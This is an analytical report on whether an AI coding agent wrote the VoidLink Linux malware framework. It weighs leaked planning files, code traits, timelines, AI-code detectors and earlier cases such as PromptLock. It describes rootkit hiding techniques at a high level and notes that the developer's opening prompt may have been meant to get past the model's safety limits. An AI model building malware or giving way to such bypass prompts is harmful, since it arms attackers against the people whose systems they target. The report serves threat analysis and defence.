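Some of VoidLink's flaws look like gaps in the specification. According to Rath, its C2 server identified itself as a VoidLink server to anyone who contacted it. That would be normal for many web programs, and an agent might include it unless told not to. The open directory that exposed the project was a different kind of mistake, which Rath attributed to the developer setting up a web server by hand.

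### Ten attempts at one problem

Files obtained by Elastic Security Labs show more trial and error than the sprint plan suggests. The ten or so attempts to hide connections from ss are in numbered files, most with a matching program to load that version. Another six files contain successive attempts to hide processes. Some comments record one approach being proposed and rejected before another is tried, which Elastic thinks may be traces of a model's reasoning.

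The CentOS 7 rootkit went through five rounds of changes. The agent or developer first fixed security and logic errors, then improved the hiding, made the code work on more systems, made it more stable and finally added defences against analysts. Labels in the code link individual fixes to these rounds. Elastic thinks the developer began each round with a broad request and the model responded with a numbered set of changes. An agent following a written plan could also have produced this pattern.

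Rootkits are hard for a coding agent to build. If a note-taking app fails, the agent can read the error message and try again a few seconds later. But a faulty kernel module can crash the whole machine, which stops the tests and may cut the agent's connection. A module that passes its tests on one kernel may also fail on another.

Rath believes the developer worked on a MacBook, which would fit Check Point's discovery of a Mac build of one plugin. The developer would have needed Linux machines for testing. TRAE can connect to remote Linux computers, so the agent may have been able to run some tests on them. But at launch, this feature officially supported only fairly recent versions of Debian and Ubuntu, so the developer may have had to test the CentOS 7 rootkit separately and report the errors to the agent.

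Elastic thinks that, in general, a person most likely set the requirements and tested on real systems, while a model wrote the first version and revised it after each failure. This is compatible with Check Point's account, because some tasks in a plan can still be hard. The developer may have followed the sprints for most of the program but worked through the rootkit's hardest problems one attempt at a time. Elastic's files could also come from another period of the project, since Elastic doesn't say when the developer made them.

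### The missing conversation and the unknown model

Check Point has only the parts of the developer's conversation with the agent that TRAE's helper files preserved. A complete record would show whether the developer made detailed technical decisions or mostly approved what the agent proposed. It is unclear whether the developer meant the opening instructions to bypass the model's safety limits.

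The underlying model is also unknown, because TRAE's users can choose between models from several companies. In the announcement, Shen named Claude 4 Sonnet as the model behind SOLO at the time, but that was months before the first VoidLink plan. TRAE later added Gemini 3 Pro to SOLO and let users connect their own models. The developer could also have used one model for the plan and another for the code.

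## How strong is the evidence that AI wrote the code?

The developer almost certainly used an AI agent, and the agent very probably wrote most of VoidLink's code. There is less evidence for Check Point Research's stronger claim that AI wrote the malware "almost entirely", because nobody has published a count of how many lines came from the agent and how many from a person. The best evidence is the files that leaked from the developer's server. Check Point's attempt to repeat the work adds some support. Clues in the code, such as odd numbering and comments that explain too much, are individually weak.

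### The leaked development files

The helper files that TRAE saved automatically are the hardest evidence to explain without AI, because they record the tool's use. According to Check Point Research, one of them ends with the agent confirming that it will go through the developer's architecture file once it receives it, which a programmer working alone has no reason to write. If Check Point describes the file correctly, the developer asked an agent to plan a C2 system. A person could still have written the code by hand from that plan.

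The planning files are weaker evidence. Check Point attributed them to a model because they were highly structured, consistently formatted and unusually detailed, but a careful project manager with a good template can write that way too. Some of the files also look like direct answers to the request that TRAE recorded, which makes the attribution more convincing.

The coding rules link the plan to the code. The first roadmap included files that set out how to write and organise every part of VoidLink. Check Point's researchers compared these rules with the recovered source code and found such a close match that they saw "little room for doubt" that the author had followed those exact instructions. They published one side-by-side example, of the headers at the top of the code files.

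The close match between the rules and the code shows that they belong together, but not which came first. A programmer could have asked a model to write down the conventions of the finished project, and those rules would fit the code perfectly. The dates count against this explanation, because the first plan is a week older than the report of 88,000 lines of code. The match also doesn't show whether a person or a model applied the rules. People can follow coding rules, though few would follow them this closely through a large program written in a hurry.

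The timestamps matter mainly because nobody can type 88,000 lines in a week. If the dates are right and the project started from very little, software must have produced most of the code. A developer can change the date on a file, but Rath's downloads in December provide a separate check on how quickly the code grew.

It seems unlikely that someone planted all these files to mislead investigators, because the same leak exposed the source code and made VoidLink much easier to detect.

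Outsiders have to rely on Check Point's descriptions and a few pictures. Check Point has good reason to keep the full specifications private, since they could help others rebuild the malware, but nobody else can check the comparison without them. Other companies have accepted the account without adding much to it. Cisco Talos thinks a small team would have struggled to build VoidLink in about two months without AI, but it took the two-month figure from Check Point's timeline. S2W's *VoidLink* (2026), a threat-intelligence company's summary of its own analysis, also describes the planning documents but doesn't say whether S2W obtained them itself.

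### Check Point's attempt to repeat the work

Check Point Research gave the leaked documents to a coding agent and had it build the framework one sprint at a time. The researchers used the ordinary version of TRAE instead of SOLO because the design step was already done. For each sprint, the agent received the coding rules, a list of features and the acceptance criteria, and tests checked each feature. The resulting code resembled VoidLink's real source code in structure and content.

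This experiment shows that an ordinary commercial agent can turn these documents into something like VoidLink. If the agent had produced broken code, or a program organised in a completely different way, Check Point's account would have looked much less likely. The researchers noted that the choice of model still affected the code's quality and style, but that the detailed instructions left the model little room for interpretation.

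For the same reason, the experiment can't show that an agent wrote the original code. A team of human programmers with these documents would probably also have produced code that looked like VoidLink. A better test would compare details that the documents don't specify, such as the names of minor variables, the order of routine checks and the mistakes. If the agent's version shared many of these with the original, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

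Check Point doesn't report such a comparison. It also doesn't say which model it used, how it measured the resemblance or whether the copy worked as an implant. Its pictures include the project's folders after the second sprint and a log of completed sprints. These show steady progress, but not how closely the result matched the finished malware.

The experiment is also limited because it skipped the design step, where a person's ideas may have mattered most. It started with finished specifications, so it can't show whether the developer typed one paragraph and accepted whatever the model proposed, or spent days correcting its plans. Malware specialists ran the experiment, and their workflow still needed a person to test the parts, join them together and refine the specifications. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a beginner could have done the same.

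### Signs in the code

Three companies have examined VoidLink's code for signs that AI wrote it. Sysdig was first, on 16 January, and put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. It didn't explain how it reached that figure, so the figure is best read as an expert's judgement. It is also the probability that AI helped at all, and many programmers were using AI for something by the end of 2025. The table lists the main signs from all three companies, with a rough rating of how strong each one is as evidence on its own.

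| Sign | Found by | How a person could produce it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug messages in the same format throughout | Sysdig | Shared logging code or a strict house style | Low |
| The name "John Doe" as filler in fake web responses | Sysdig | Programmers have long used it as a placeholder | Low |
| The label "v3" on everything | Sysdig | Renumbering every part for a new release | Low |
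| Response templates with every possible field | Sysdig | Ordinary tools that generate code | Low |
| Start-up phases with number 7 missing and 5 used twice | Downing | Deleting one step and adding another | Low |
| Long rows of equals signs as dividers | Downing | A common habit among programmers | Very low |
| Identical decorative headers in every file | Elastic | A template or the project's coding rules | Low |
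| Comments that explain obvious steps | Elastic | A beginner, a teacher or copied tutorial code | Medium |
| Fixes numbered by round | Elastic | Working through a checklist | Medium |
| Rejected approaches left in the comments | Elastic | Notes on failed attempts | Medium |

The numbering mistake is the best known of these signs but one of the least useful. Downing thinks a model wrote the start-up code in response to separate prompts, with nothing to keep the numbers consistent. This is plausible, because an agent in a new session may not have a record of where the last one stopped. But people also delete a step and forget to renumber the rest. A model that wrote the whole sequence at once would probably have numbered it correctly, so the mistake mainly shows that the code changed over time.

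Downing also contrasts VoidLink's wordy debug messages with those of professional malware developers, who keep such messages short and remove them before release. That is a fair description of finished malware, but VoidLink was still changing every day, and any developer would want detailed messages while looking for bugs. S2W expected the developer to remove or disguise many of these messages in later versions.

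"John Doe" could also have come from example code that a person copied. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, told Zorz (2026) in an interview for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* that placeholder names have long turned up in malware because authors copy example code from the internet. She still sees them, whether the author copied the code by hand or got it from a model.

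Elastic Security Labs calls the decorative headers a hallmark of AI-written code because kernel programmers nearly always use plain ones. But Check Point also used file headers as its published example of code that followed the written rules. If the same rules applied to the rootkit, any author who followed them would have produced these uniform headers, so the headers and the match with the rules are partly the same evidence. Nobody has published a comparison of Elastic's files with Check Point's rules.

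The comments about rejected approaches are probably the best code-level sign, because they read like a model's reasoning. In one file, Elastic found a comment about an approach the author had tried, then a second approach, then a suggestion to try something else, followed by code that implements the suggestion. Programmers also leave notes about failed attempts, but they usually write them for later readers and don't argue with themselves in the middle of a function.

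Research on ordinary software offers some support for these signs. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI-written code was more repetitive and often contained unused parts and leftover debugging. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared likely AI code from real projects with similar human code and found that the AI code had more comments but much the same structure. But many people also write long comments, and an average difference across many programs can't show who wrote a particular one.

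### How independent are the three analyses?

The ten signs are each weak, and they overlap, so together they make a weaker case than ten independent signs would. The implant Downing took apart has the same fingerprint as one of the five files Sysdig studied, so their two lists are partly based on the same program.

Sysdig was also the only one of the three to publish before Check Point reported the leaked files. Downing and Elastic already knew that AI had probably written VoidLink, and analysts who expect signs of AI are more likely to find them. A blind test would help, in which analysts try to pick out the AI-written code from a mix of VoidLink and human-written attack frameworks of a similar size, but nobody appears to have run one.

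Elastic's files and Sysdig's overlap as well. One of Sysdig's samples contained the rootkit's source code, and both companies quote the same Chinese comment, which describes eBPF as a more stable way to hide connections from the ss tool. This is better evidence that Elastic's files belong to VoidLink than the shared language and cloud provider are. The two companies therefore read at least some of the same text but drew different conclusions about its author.

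### Fluent Chinese and knowledge of the kernel

Sysdig counted the Chinese comments as evidence of human expertise because they were technically precise and didn't read like machine translation. But Elastic thought the comments sounded like a model's writing because they explained things no experienced kernel programmer would bother to explain.

Sysdig's argument would have been good a few years earlier, when someone who didn't know Chinese had to write Chinese comments with translation software that made obvious mistakes. A language model can write fluent Chinese, and the TRAE files suggest that the agent did so in this project. The comments are still reasonable evidence that the developer worked in Chinese, but they don't show who wrote them.

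The kernel knowledge has a similar problem. Sysdig was impressed that the author knew a change in Linux 5.7 had broken a common rootkit technique, and knew a way around it. Elastic describes the same workaround as the standard method on newer kernels, made popular by earlier rootkits. Models learn from public code and discussions, so they can reproduce a published technique as easily as an expert can. Rath saw no new techniques in VoidLink.

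The choice of Zig may be the best sign of human involvement on Sysdig's list. A model left to choose a language for a Linux program would probably pick a more common one, such as C, Go or Rust. But a person could have asked for Zig in one sentence of a specification without knowing how to program in it.

Elastic's argument is stronger, but it has limits too. Its example is a comment stating that the next three lines decrypt some data, which any kernel programmer could see at a glance. An expert writing for personal use would leave that comment out, but a beginner might include it, and so might someone who planned to sell the source code or hand it to colleagues. Check Point itself first took VoidLink's thorough documentation as a sign of a commercial product.

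The two observations are more useful together than separately. A model often produces kernel techniques that would be surprising from a beginner in the same file as explanations that would be surprising from an expert. This mixture fits Elastic's reading better than Sysdig's, but it isn't proof, because a learner who copied an expert's code and added notes would leave a similar one.

None of this shows how much the developer knew. If a model could supply the Chinese text, the kernel techniques and the explanations, the comments would look the same whether its user was an expert or had a moderate knowledge of Linux.

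### How much of the work was the developer's?

Four companies have described how the developer and the AI divided the work. Their accounts differ partly because they measure different things.

| | Sysdig | Check Point | Elastic | S2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | AI wrote repetitive parts | AI wrote almost all of it | AI wrote first versions and fixes | AI wrote most of it |
| Design | Developer supplied the architecture | AI developed the developer's guidelines into an architecture and a plan | Developer set the requirements | Developer led the planning and specifications |
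| Security knowledge | Developer supplied it | Developer had a lot of it | Moderate Linux knowledge could be enough | Not discussed |
| Testing | Not discussed | AI ran tests and the developer reviewed the results | Developer tested on real systems | Not discussed |

Check Point's report backs up Sysdig's hypothesis, as The Hacker News wrote, but only on the use of AI, not on how the developer and the AI divided the work. Sysdig published before anyone had described the planning files, and its estimate of the AI's role in writing the code now looks too low.

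Sysdig may still be partly right about the design, depending on what was in the architecture file mentioned in the TRAE document. If the file contained a detailed design by the developer, a person was the architect and the agent filled in the rest. The person contributed much less if it was half a page of notes or if another model wrote it. Check Point hasn't published the file's contents, and outsiders would probably learn more about the developer's share from them than from any further study of the code.

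S2W's statement that the developer led the specification work is compatible with Check Point's view that a model wrote the documents. A person can lead the writing of a plan by choosing its subject, rejecting bad drafts and asking for changes, without typing much of the final text.

The phrase "almost entirely" is also less informative than it sounds, because a count of lines is a poor measure of who did the hardest work. The three stand-alone versions of the rootkit in Elastic's collection have 1,148, 767 and 876 lines, or 2,791 in total, which is about 3% of 88,000. The developer could have written all three by hand, and AI would still have written 97% of a program that size. Elastic's evidence suggests that the developer didn't write them that way.

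Elastic's phrase, a "human-LLM collaboration", is safer but vague, since it would fit nearly any division of the work. The public evidence best supports the view that an agent wrote most of the code, including much of the rootkit, while a person chose the goals, tested the results on real machines and decided what to fix. The evidence doesn't rule out a few thousand lines written by hand.

### Can analysts recognise AI-written malware from the code alone?

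Check Point's statements differ on how visible AI involvement is. In March, Check Point Research called the AI's role in VoidLink "invisible" until the leak. A Check Point post for customers went further, saying that AI involvement "leaves no traces in the code itself". A later summary of Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) called it "often invisible in the finished artifact", which is easier to defend.

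Sysdig had already inferred AI assistance from the binaries, so the strongest version of the claim can't be right. But Sysdig left a 20–30% chance that AI had played no part, and it underestimated how much of the code the AI had written. Without the leak, analysts would probably have concluded that a skilled programmer wrote VoidLink with some help from AI.

Check Point's researchers also rely on traces in code. Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026), published two days after their second VoidLink report, examines a malicious script from a hacking group with links to North Korea. The researchers concluded from the script alone that AI had helped write it. They wrote that its tidy structure and comments were not enough to show this. The better clue was a comment containing the phrase "your permanent project UUID", a kind of identification number. A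 model writes such comments to tell its user which value to fill in, while a programmer working alone rarely addresses anyone.

Google's threat-intelligence team made a similar inference in May about a criminals' program for getting past two-factor authentication. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), the program contained teaching notes, neat textbook-style code and an invented severity score of the kind security organisations give to known flaws. The criminals had no obvious reason to make up a score for their own secret exploit, but models often invent official-looking details. Analysts have published nothing from VoidLink's code that points to AI quite as strongly.

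Both of those cases involved scripts, which run from readable text and so can keep their comments. Compiled programs lose their comments, though Kaye points out that their log messages can still look suspiciously tidy. VoidLink gave analysts an unusual amount to read because its developer left in the debug messages and included the rootkit's source code in one version. A more careful developer could have removed nearly everything in the table of signs. Kaye also says that, as far as she knows, she hasn't yet taken apart fully AI-written malware in her current job. That may be because it is rare in her field, or because she couldn't tell.

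Check Point Research advises assuming by default that AI was involved in any new malware. This makes sense for a defender who wants to know how quickly a program might change, but it can't help anyone decide who wrote a particular program, since the assumption is the same for every program.

Automatic detectors can't yet reliably identify AI-written code. The detector in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) scored 0.993 out of 1 in validation, but only 0.845 on a test with programming languages and types of program that weren't in its training data. VoidLink's implant is written in Zig, an uncommon language, so a detector might well be less accurate on it too.

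*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose language models on solutions to 18 programming problems. Each problem had one human solution and seven from different AI tools. Two of the dedicated detectors labelled almost everything as AI-written. Half the samples in each comparison were AI-written, so these detectors were right half the time even though they couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The best general model, GPT-5-mini, scored between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on which tool had written the code. When Djire told it to look first at features such as comments, names and the program's purpose, its score fell to between 0.25 and 0.40, although similar guidance helped some other models.

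Djire's results show that detectors do badly on unfamiliar code, whatever its age. The paper's title suggests that they fail because code-writing models keep improving, but the AI solutions in the test came from fairly old tools. The samples were also small programs, each with a single author. People and models probably wrote VoidLink together, and Djire leaves that kind of code to future research.

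## Did one person build it from nothing in under a week?

The developer probably didn't start from nothing, and the week covers only a first working version. Press reports often merged three claims that rest on different evidence: that one person built VoidLink, that they started from nothing, and that the work took less than a week. CyberInsider, for example, wrote that a single actor had developed the malware in "just under a week" and called it a platform built "from the ground up". Check Point Research, however, had said that one person "likely" directed the work, that the project began with some existing code, and that the week ended with a first working implant. The Hacker News quoted the point about the first working implant correctly.

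### The week

The calculation depends on two files from the developer's server. The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025, and a test report dated 4 December describes working software with more than 88,000 lines of code. That is about 12,600 lines a day over seven days. Rath told Cybersecurity Today that the timestamps pointed to six days, which would raise the rate to about 14,700 lines a day. Even at the slower rate, a person working around the clock would have had to write nearly nine lines a minute.

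A model can easily write that fast. Suppose a line of code takes ten tokens, which are pieces of text often about as long as a short word, and the model produces 50 tokens a second. It would need about five hours to write 88,000 lines. Planning, testing and repairs usually take much longer than the writing, but the agent would have had the rest of the week for them. The speed is therefore good evidence that an agent did the work, and it gives no reason to doubt the dates.

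The 4 December date is more reliable than the 27 November one because someone had submitted a compiled copy of VoidLink to VirusTotal by then, and VirusTotal records when files arrive. Nothing comparable supports 27 November. Check Point Research says many of the files carried timestamps because AI-written documentation tends to be thorough, so the AI may have written some of the dates itself. Unless the software around a model supplies today's date, the date it writes may be wrong.

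Work may also have begun before the earliest surviving plan. The developer already had a file about the C2 architecture when the planning began, and Check Point gives no date for it. The company says only that development "likely" started in late November. If that date is wrong, the real one is more likely to be earlier than later, because people lose or delete early drafts more often than they backdate plans. A week is close to the shortest development time consistent with the files.

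VoidLink took longer than that week to become the framework that Check Point described in January. The researchers recalled first seeing what looked like a functional development build, which then grew into a "comprehensive, modular framework" as the developer added components and set up C2 servers. Rath found new features nearly every day in December. On 13 January, 47 days after the date on the first plan, Check Point Research still described peer-to-peer networking as unfinished. Rath's remark on the podcast that "this whole thing" took six days doesn't fit his account of the following weeks.

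Much of the confusion comes from figures that measure different things.

| Time | Source | What it seems to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Six days | Rath | The code, judging by the timestamps |
| Under a week | Check Point Research | The first working implant |
| About two months | Cisco Talos | Development as a whole |

The last two could both be right. An implant that works after one week can take another month or more to become a framework.

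### 88,000 lines of what?

The figure of 88,000 lines comes from the project's own test report, which an AI model probably wrote along with the other documents. Nobody has published an independent count. Check Point Research has the source code and could easily count the lines, but it only repeats the developer's number. In January it wrote that VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines. In March it wrote of "over 88,000 lines of functional code", which suggests that every line does something useful.

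Check Point doesn't say whether the count includes blank lines, comments, tests or libraries that other people wrote. Including them could change the total a lot. Elastic Security Labs' collection of rootkit files, for example, contains three copies of a header that describes the Linux kernel's internal data. A tool generates this kind of file, and one copy often runs to more than 100,000 lines. A single full-length copy would have pushed the count past 88,000 by itself, so the test report must have left such files out or covered a project that didn't have them yet.

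Other material in the published files would also increase a line count, such as about ten attempts to hide connections from the ss tool, comments that explain obvious steps, and the wordy debug messages that Downing found. Some plugins are near-copies of others.

Even an exact line count would be a poor measure of effort. A good programmer may spend a day replacing 500 clumsy lines with 50 better ones, which would count as negative work. The ss problem was one of the hardest in the rootkit, and its solution is a short program. Line counts were always a rough way to judge human work, but people had a reason not to type more than they needed. An agent's user can produce extra lines with almost no effort. The figure is good evidence that VoidLink was a large program by early December and that nobody typed it by hand, but it can't show how much skilled work went into it.

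### Twenty weeks, thirty weeks or two months

*How AI built VoidLink malware in just seven days* (Gülen, 2026) describes a developer completing a 30-week project in less than a week. Taken literally, this means that AI made the work at least 30 times faster. The plan also assigned the work to three teams, so counting each team's time separately would raise the figure to 90. The earliest plan covers only 20 weeks, which gives 20 times for one team or 60 for three. Check Point Research reports both lengths without explaining the difference, but later planning files may have added work to the original schedule.

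These ratios don't measure how much time the developer saved, because an AI model wrote the schedule and no team ever tried to meet it. Three real teams might have needed ten weeks or sixty. The comparison is also uneven, since the plan covers the whole framework and the week covers only a first working version.

In January, Check Point Research was fairly careful about the 30-week estimate, writing that the developer's files "presented" the work as a 30-week effort. In March it stated the estimate as fact, writing that VoidLink "normally would have been a 30-week engineering effort" for three teams. The estimate came from a schedule that a model wrote for teams that didn't exist.

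Cisco Talos offers a better comparison. It thinks a small team without AI would struggle to build VoidLink in about two months. Talos has studied similar attack frameworks, including Manjusaka and Alchimist, since 2022, so its opinion is informed, but it is still an opinion. Talos also doesn't say how long a small team would need, so its view is consistent with either three months or a year.

The developer very probably saved a great deal of time by using AI, but nobody can reliably say how much. A proper measurement would compare the time it takes to build VoidLink from the leaked documents with AI against the time experienced programmers need without it. Check Point's researchers attempted the AI rebuild and wrote that the model implemented the code "quickly", but they didn't publish the number of hours. Few companies would pay a team to spend months writing malware for the other side of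 the comparison.

### What existed before 27 November

Check Point Research believes the developer gave the agent a small codebase to start from, a "thin skeleton" that the agent later rewrote, so even by its account VoidLink wasn't built from nothing. One heading in its January report reads "Generating VoidLink from Scratch", but that section describes the researchers' own experiment, which began with finished specifications.

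A small starting codebase would barely change the daily rate. If the developer began with 5,000 lines and the agent kept them all, the agent still had to write nearly 12,000 lines a day. But even a small prototype can solve difficult problems, such as how the implant and its server exchange messages, and that would make the agent's job much easier. CyberInsider's phrase "from the ground up" is fair if it means that VoidLink wasn't a modified copy of somebody else's malware, but misleading if readers think the developer started with no existing code on 27 November.

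The victims that Cisco Talos traced back to September are stronger evidence against the idea that the developer started from nothing. Talos reconciles them with Check Point's dates by linking the victims to version 1.0 and the November documents to version 2.0. If so, the developer spent that week rebuilding a tool that intruders had already tried on real companies. The developer would have known which features were useful and what tended to break, and the code given to the agent could have been all or part of version 1.0.

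This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Talos hasn't published a sample of version 1.0 or said how much code the two versions share. A tool that intruders used for months also seems like more than a skeleton, although the developer may have given the agent only part of it. Or someone else may have written version 1.0.

The version numbers are poor evidence. The first file Rath found was already labelled 3.0, only about a week after a plan for version 2.0. Either the project went through a whole version in days or the numbers mean very little. Two of the 35 plugins on Check Point's list have no version number, although Sysdig took the label "v3" on every part as a sign of AI-written code. One of those two is a small demonstration plugin that also exists in a v3 edition with nearly the same description, which suggests the developer changed the plugin format at least once. In an ordinary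 project that might point to months of development, but with a coding agent the change could have taken an afternoon.

The four generations of the rootkit that Elastic describes also look like signs of a longer history, but Elastic doesn't date any of them. The earliest targets CentOS 7, which came out in 2014, but companies kept using it for many years, so a developer could have had good reason to write code for it in late 2025. The file for that generation has "v2" in its name and probably had a predecessor. Elastic says every variant, even the earliest, is labelled version 3.0, but that number is part of the rootkit's disguise as an AMD driver, so it doesn't reliably tie them all to the December version of VoidLink.

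The third generation's eBPF code for hiding connections from ss existed by 16 January, when Sysdig quoted a comment about it. All four generations existed by 12 March, the date of Elastic's signature. Neither date helps establish when the work began.

Rath recalled that the file he found in early December included several rootkits, so at least some of the rootkit work was complete by about the end of the first week. Kernel code is also the part of VoidLink that would be hardest for an agent to write quickly. If any large part of VoidLink is older than the November plan, the rootkit is a good candidate, but no published file proves that it is older.

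### One developer or several?

Check Point Research doesn't list its reasons for believing in a single developer. The published material contains five that it could have used.

| Evidence | Why it suggests one person | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model invented the three teams | The clearest sign of a group disappears | A real group whose plan used imaginary teams |
| An agent can write code this fast | The project didn't need a group | A group sharing an agent |
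| TRAE saved one opening set of instructions | One user started the planning | Several people agreeing on the instructions first |
| Rath believes the developer used a MacBook | The work may have come from one computer | Colleagues whose computers left no traces |
| The server exposed all the project's files | No colleague noticed the mistake | Groups make such mistakes too |

The first two show only that one person could have built it. The instructions and the MacBook are more direct evidence, but they cover only the leaked material. On the podcast, Rath was "pretty much sure" there was one developer, and he may have seen files that point more clearly to a single person. A record of who saved each change to the code would help, but Check Point hasn't published one. ByteDance might know how many accounts were involved, though two people can share an account.

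Other analysts' wording doesn't help establish how many people built VoidLink. Sysdig thought one skilled developer was the most likely author but wrote of "developers" in the same analysis. Elastic repeats Check Point's conclusion about a single developer, then refers to "the developers" when it discusses the rootkit. The plurals are probably habits of speech.

Analysts used to estimate the size of a team partly by looking for differences in coding style or parts that didn't fit together. An agent makes both clues unreliable. If several people give it the same coding rules, their code will look like one person's work. A single person who opens a new session may get code that doesn't match what the agent wrote the day before. The mismatched command numbers in the rootkit's control channels could have come from two programmers or from one programmer working on two different days.

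Cisco Talos did not adopt the single-developer account. It wrote that VoidLink's development "seems to be split into teams", though these may be the fictional teams from the plan. The operators it observed had some of VoidLink's source code and could control implants without the C2 server. Operators with that access may have contributed code, tested early builds or asked for features, even if only one person instructed the agent.

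The claim that one person developed VoidLink is therefore strongest for the work directed through the agent in late November and December. It is much weaker for VoidLink's whole history, especially if a version 1.0 existed by September.

Together, the sources support at most the claim that a developer, probably working alone with a coding agent, had a working VoidLink implant by 4 December 2025, about a week after the date on the earliest known plan. The developer began with a written design and some existing code, and may have been rebuilding a tool that intruders had used since September. According to the project's own report, the software had more than 88,000 lines by 4 December. The rest of the framework took at least several more weeks.

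## Was VoidLink the first case of its kind?

AI had written malware before VoidLink, sometimes for people who could hardly program. Check Point Research made a narrower claim in its report of 20 January 2026, calling VoidLink the "first evidently documented case" of a new era and describing it as a truly advanced malware framework that AI had written almost entirely, likely under one person's direction.

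"Evidently documented" probably means backed by solid evidence, since Check Point also calls VoidLink an "evidence based case". The phrase limits the claim to known cases. "Truly advanced" leaves out crude malware and close copies of open-source tools, and "almost entirely" leaves out malware whose author used AI for only a few parts. "Likely" applies only to the number of people, so VoidLink could still be the first of its kind if it turned out to have three developers.

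In March, Check Point Research changed its wording and called VoidLink the first documented case of AI producing "truly advanced, deployment-ready malware". That description is hard to reconcile with the broken plugin and unfinished networking that the same researchers had found in January.

Some of the press widened the claim further. Calcalist reported that VoidLink was the first documented case of advanced malware "developed using AI". Without "almost entirely", that description covers any advanced malware whose author asked a model for help, and VoidLink was probably not the first of those. Techzine's *As VoidLink proves, malware is becoming AI-driven* stayed closer to Check Point, describing the first convincing evidence of AI as the driving force behind an advanced framework. EM360Tech went furthest, saying VoidLink proved that "fully AI-generated malware development" was no longer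 theoretical. TechRadar's headline announced sophisticated AI-generated malware, but the article said further down that VoidLink wasn't fully AI-generated. Infosecurity Magazine was more careful than Check Point, writing that AI had "likely" generated almost all of VoidLink.

### FunkSec

In its January report, Check Point names only one earlier case, FunkSec. This group appeared in late 2024 and sold ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) describes a group that looked more dangerous than it was. FunkSec claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month, but some of the stolen data it published came from older leaks. The researchers think an inexperienced programmer in Algeria wrote the ransomware, and another member once asked on a hacking forum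 what hackers do with leaked data.

The main evidence that the group used AI is the comments in its tools, which are long and in perfect English, although its members otherwise wrote very basic English. The researchers found similar comments in part of the ransomware's source code, which the author had apparently uploaded to VirusTotal. FunkSec also boasted about using AI, but Check Point thinks the group had probably just given its source code to a model and posted the reply. If so, the posts contain a model's description of ransomware that already existed. Kaspersky, another security company, found comments that a model seemed to have left as placeholders for missing code, and mismatched commands for different operating systems.

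FunkSec's ransomware worked, and the group released new versions within days of each other. When one version first appeared on VirusTotal, only three antivirus engines detected it. But the program was clumsy. It ran some routines repeatedly where typical ransomware runs them once, and it called its folder-encryption function from five different places. Kaspersky was more impressed, because few ransomware programs combine encryption, data theft and self-removal in a single file. Neither company described anything like VoidLink's rootkits, and neither could say how much of the code came from AI. FunkSec's ransomware therefore does not qualify as the first advanced case.

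### The ransomware seller and the Windows specialist

A stronger candidate for the first case appears in the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The report came out in August, five months before Check Point's claim. It describes someone in the United Kingdom who had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a version with a control page and C2 tools cost $800, and a separate tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

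According to Anthropic, the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix complicated faults without Claude. The ransomware still had strong encryption, deleted Windows' backup copies and used several methods to avoid monitoring by security products. Anthropic considered the ransomware capable, but reported no victims and no tests of how often it got past real defences.

The evidence in this case differs from FunkSec's because Anthropic runs the model and could see what the seller asked for. It followed the project from basic encryption to more advanced ways of delivering the malware. That evidence is better in one respect than the evidence on VoidLink, because Check Point has only parts of the developer's conversation with the agent. But Anthropic published pictures of the seller's adverts, not the conversations, so outsiders have to trust its account, much as they have to trust Check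 Point's description of the planning files.

The British seller's ransomware arguably meets most of Check Point's conditions. AI seems to have written nearly all of it, one person seems to have directed the work, and the more expensive kit was a set of programs with its own control page, which is close to a framework. It differs from VoidLink mainly on the condition that the malware be "truly advanced", a term Check Point doesn't define. VoidLink does seem considerably more advanced, especially in its rootkits, but nobody has published a direct comparison. A reader with a slightly less strict definition of "advanced" could call the seller's kit the first.

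Anthropic's report also briefly describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows very well but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. The malware could take screenshots and steal data, and it posed as ordinary programs such as Zoom. Samples turned up on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. People submitted them from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a possible sign of real attacks.

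This malware sounds much smaller than VoidLink, but its developer wasn't a beginner. That casts doubt on another of Check Point's claims, that VoidLink was the first evidence-based case to show how dangerous AI can be in the hands of "more capable malware developers". Check Point doesn't discuss either of the malware developers Anthropic described in its January report. It may have considered their malware too simple to count, or wanted evidence it could examine for itself.

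### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. When run, the malware sent written instructions it contained to an open-weight OpenAI model, one that anybody can download and run (ESET, 2025). The model wrote small scripts to search the computer, copy selected files and encrypt them, and PromptLock ran each script as it arrived. ESET hadn't seen PromptLock in any attack and thought it was unfinished or a proof of concept.

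PromptLock came from New York University. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a research prototype built to show that a model could run a whole ransomware attack without a person's help. Raz told CyberScoop (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*) that the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during its final tests, and that ESET had found it there without knowing where it came from. The episode shows that a research prototype on VirusTotal can look just like new criminal malware.

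The prototype worked in four phases: it studied the computer, chose valuable files, attacked them and wrote a ransom note that mentioned what it had found. After the model wrote a script, a second request had it check the result and suggest corrections if the script had failed. The researchers deliberately left out ways to gain higher privileges, avoid security products or spread to other machines. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program doesn't work outside the laboratory.

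The researchers explained what AI did in this case, so there is little doubt about it. They built the main program, and the model wrote the scripts while the program ran. With VoidLink, by contrast, an agent wrote most of the program beforehand, and none of the published analyses describes the malware calling a model.

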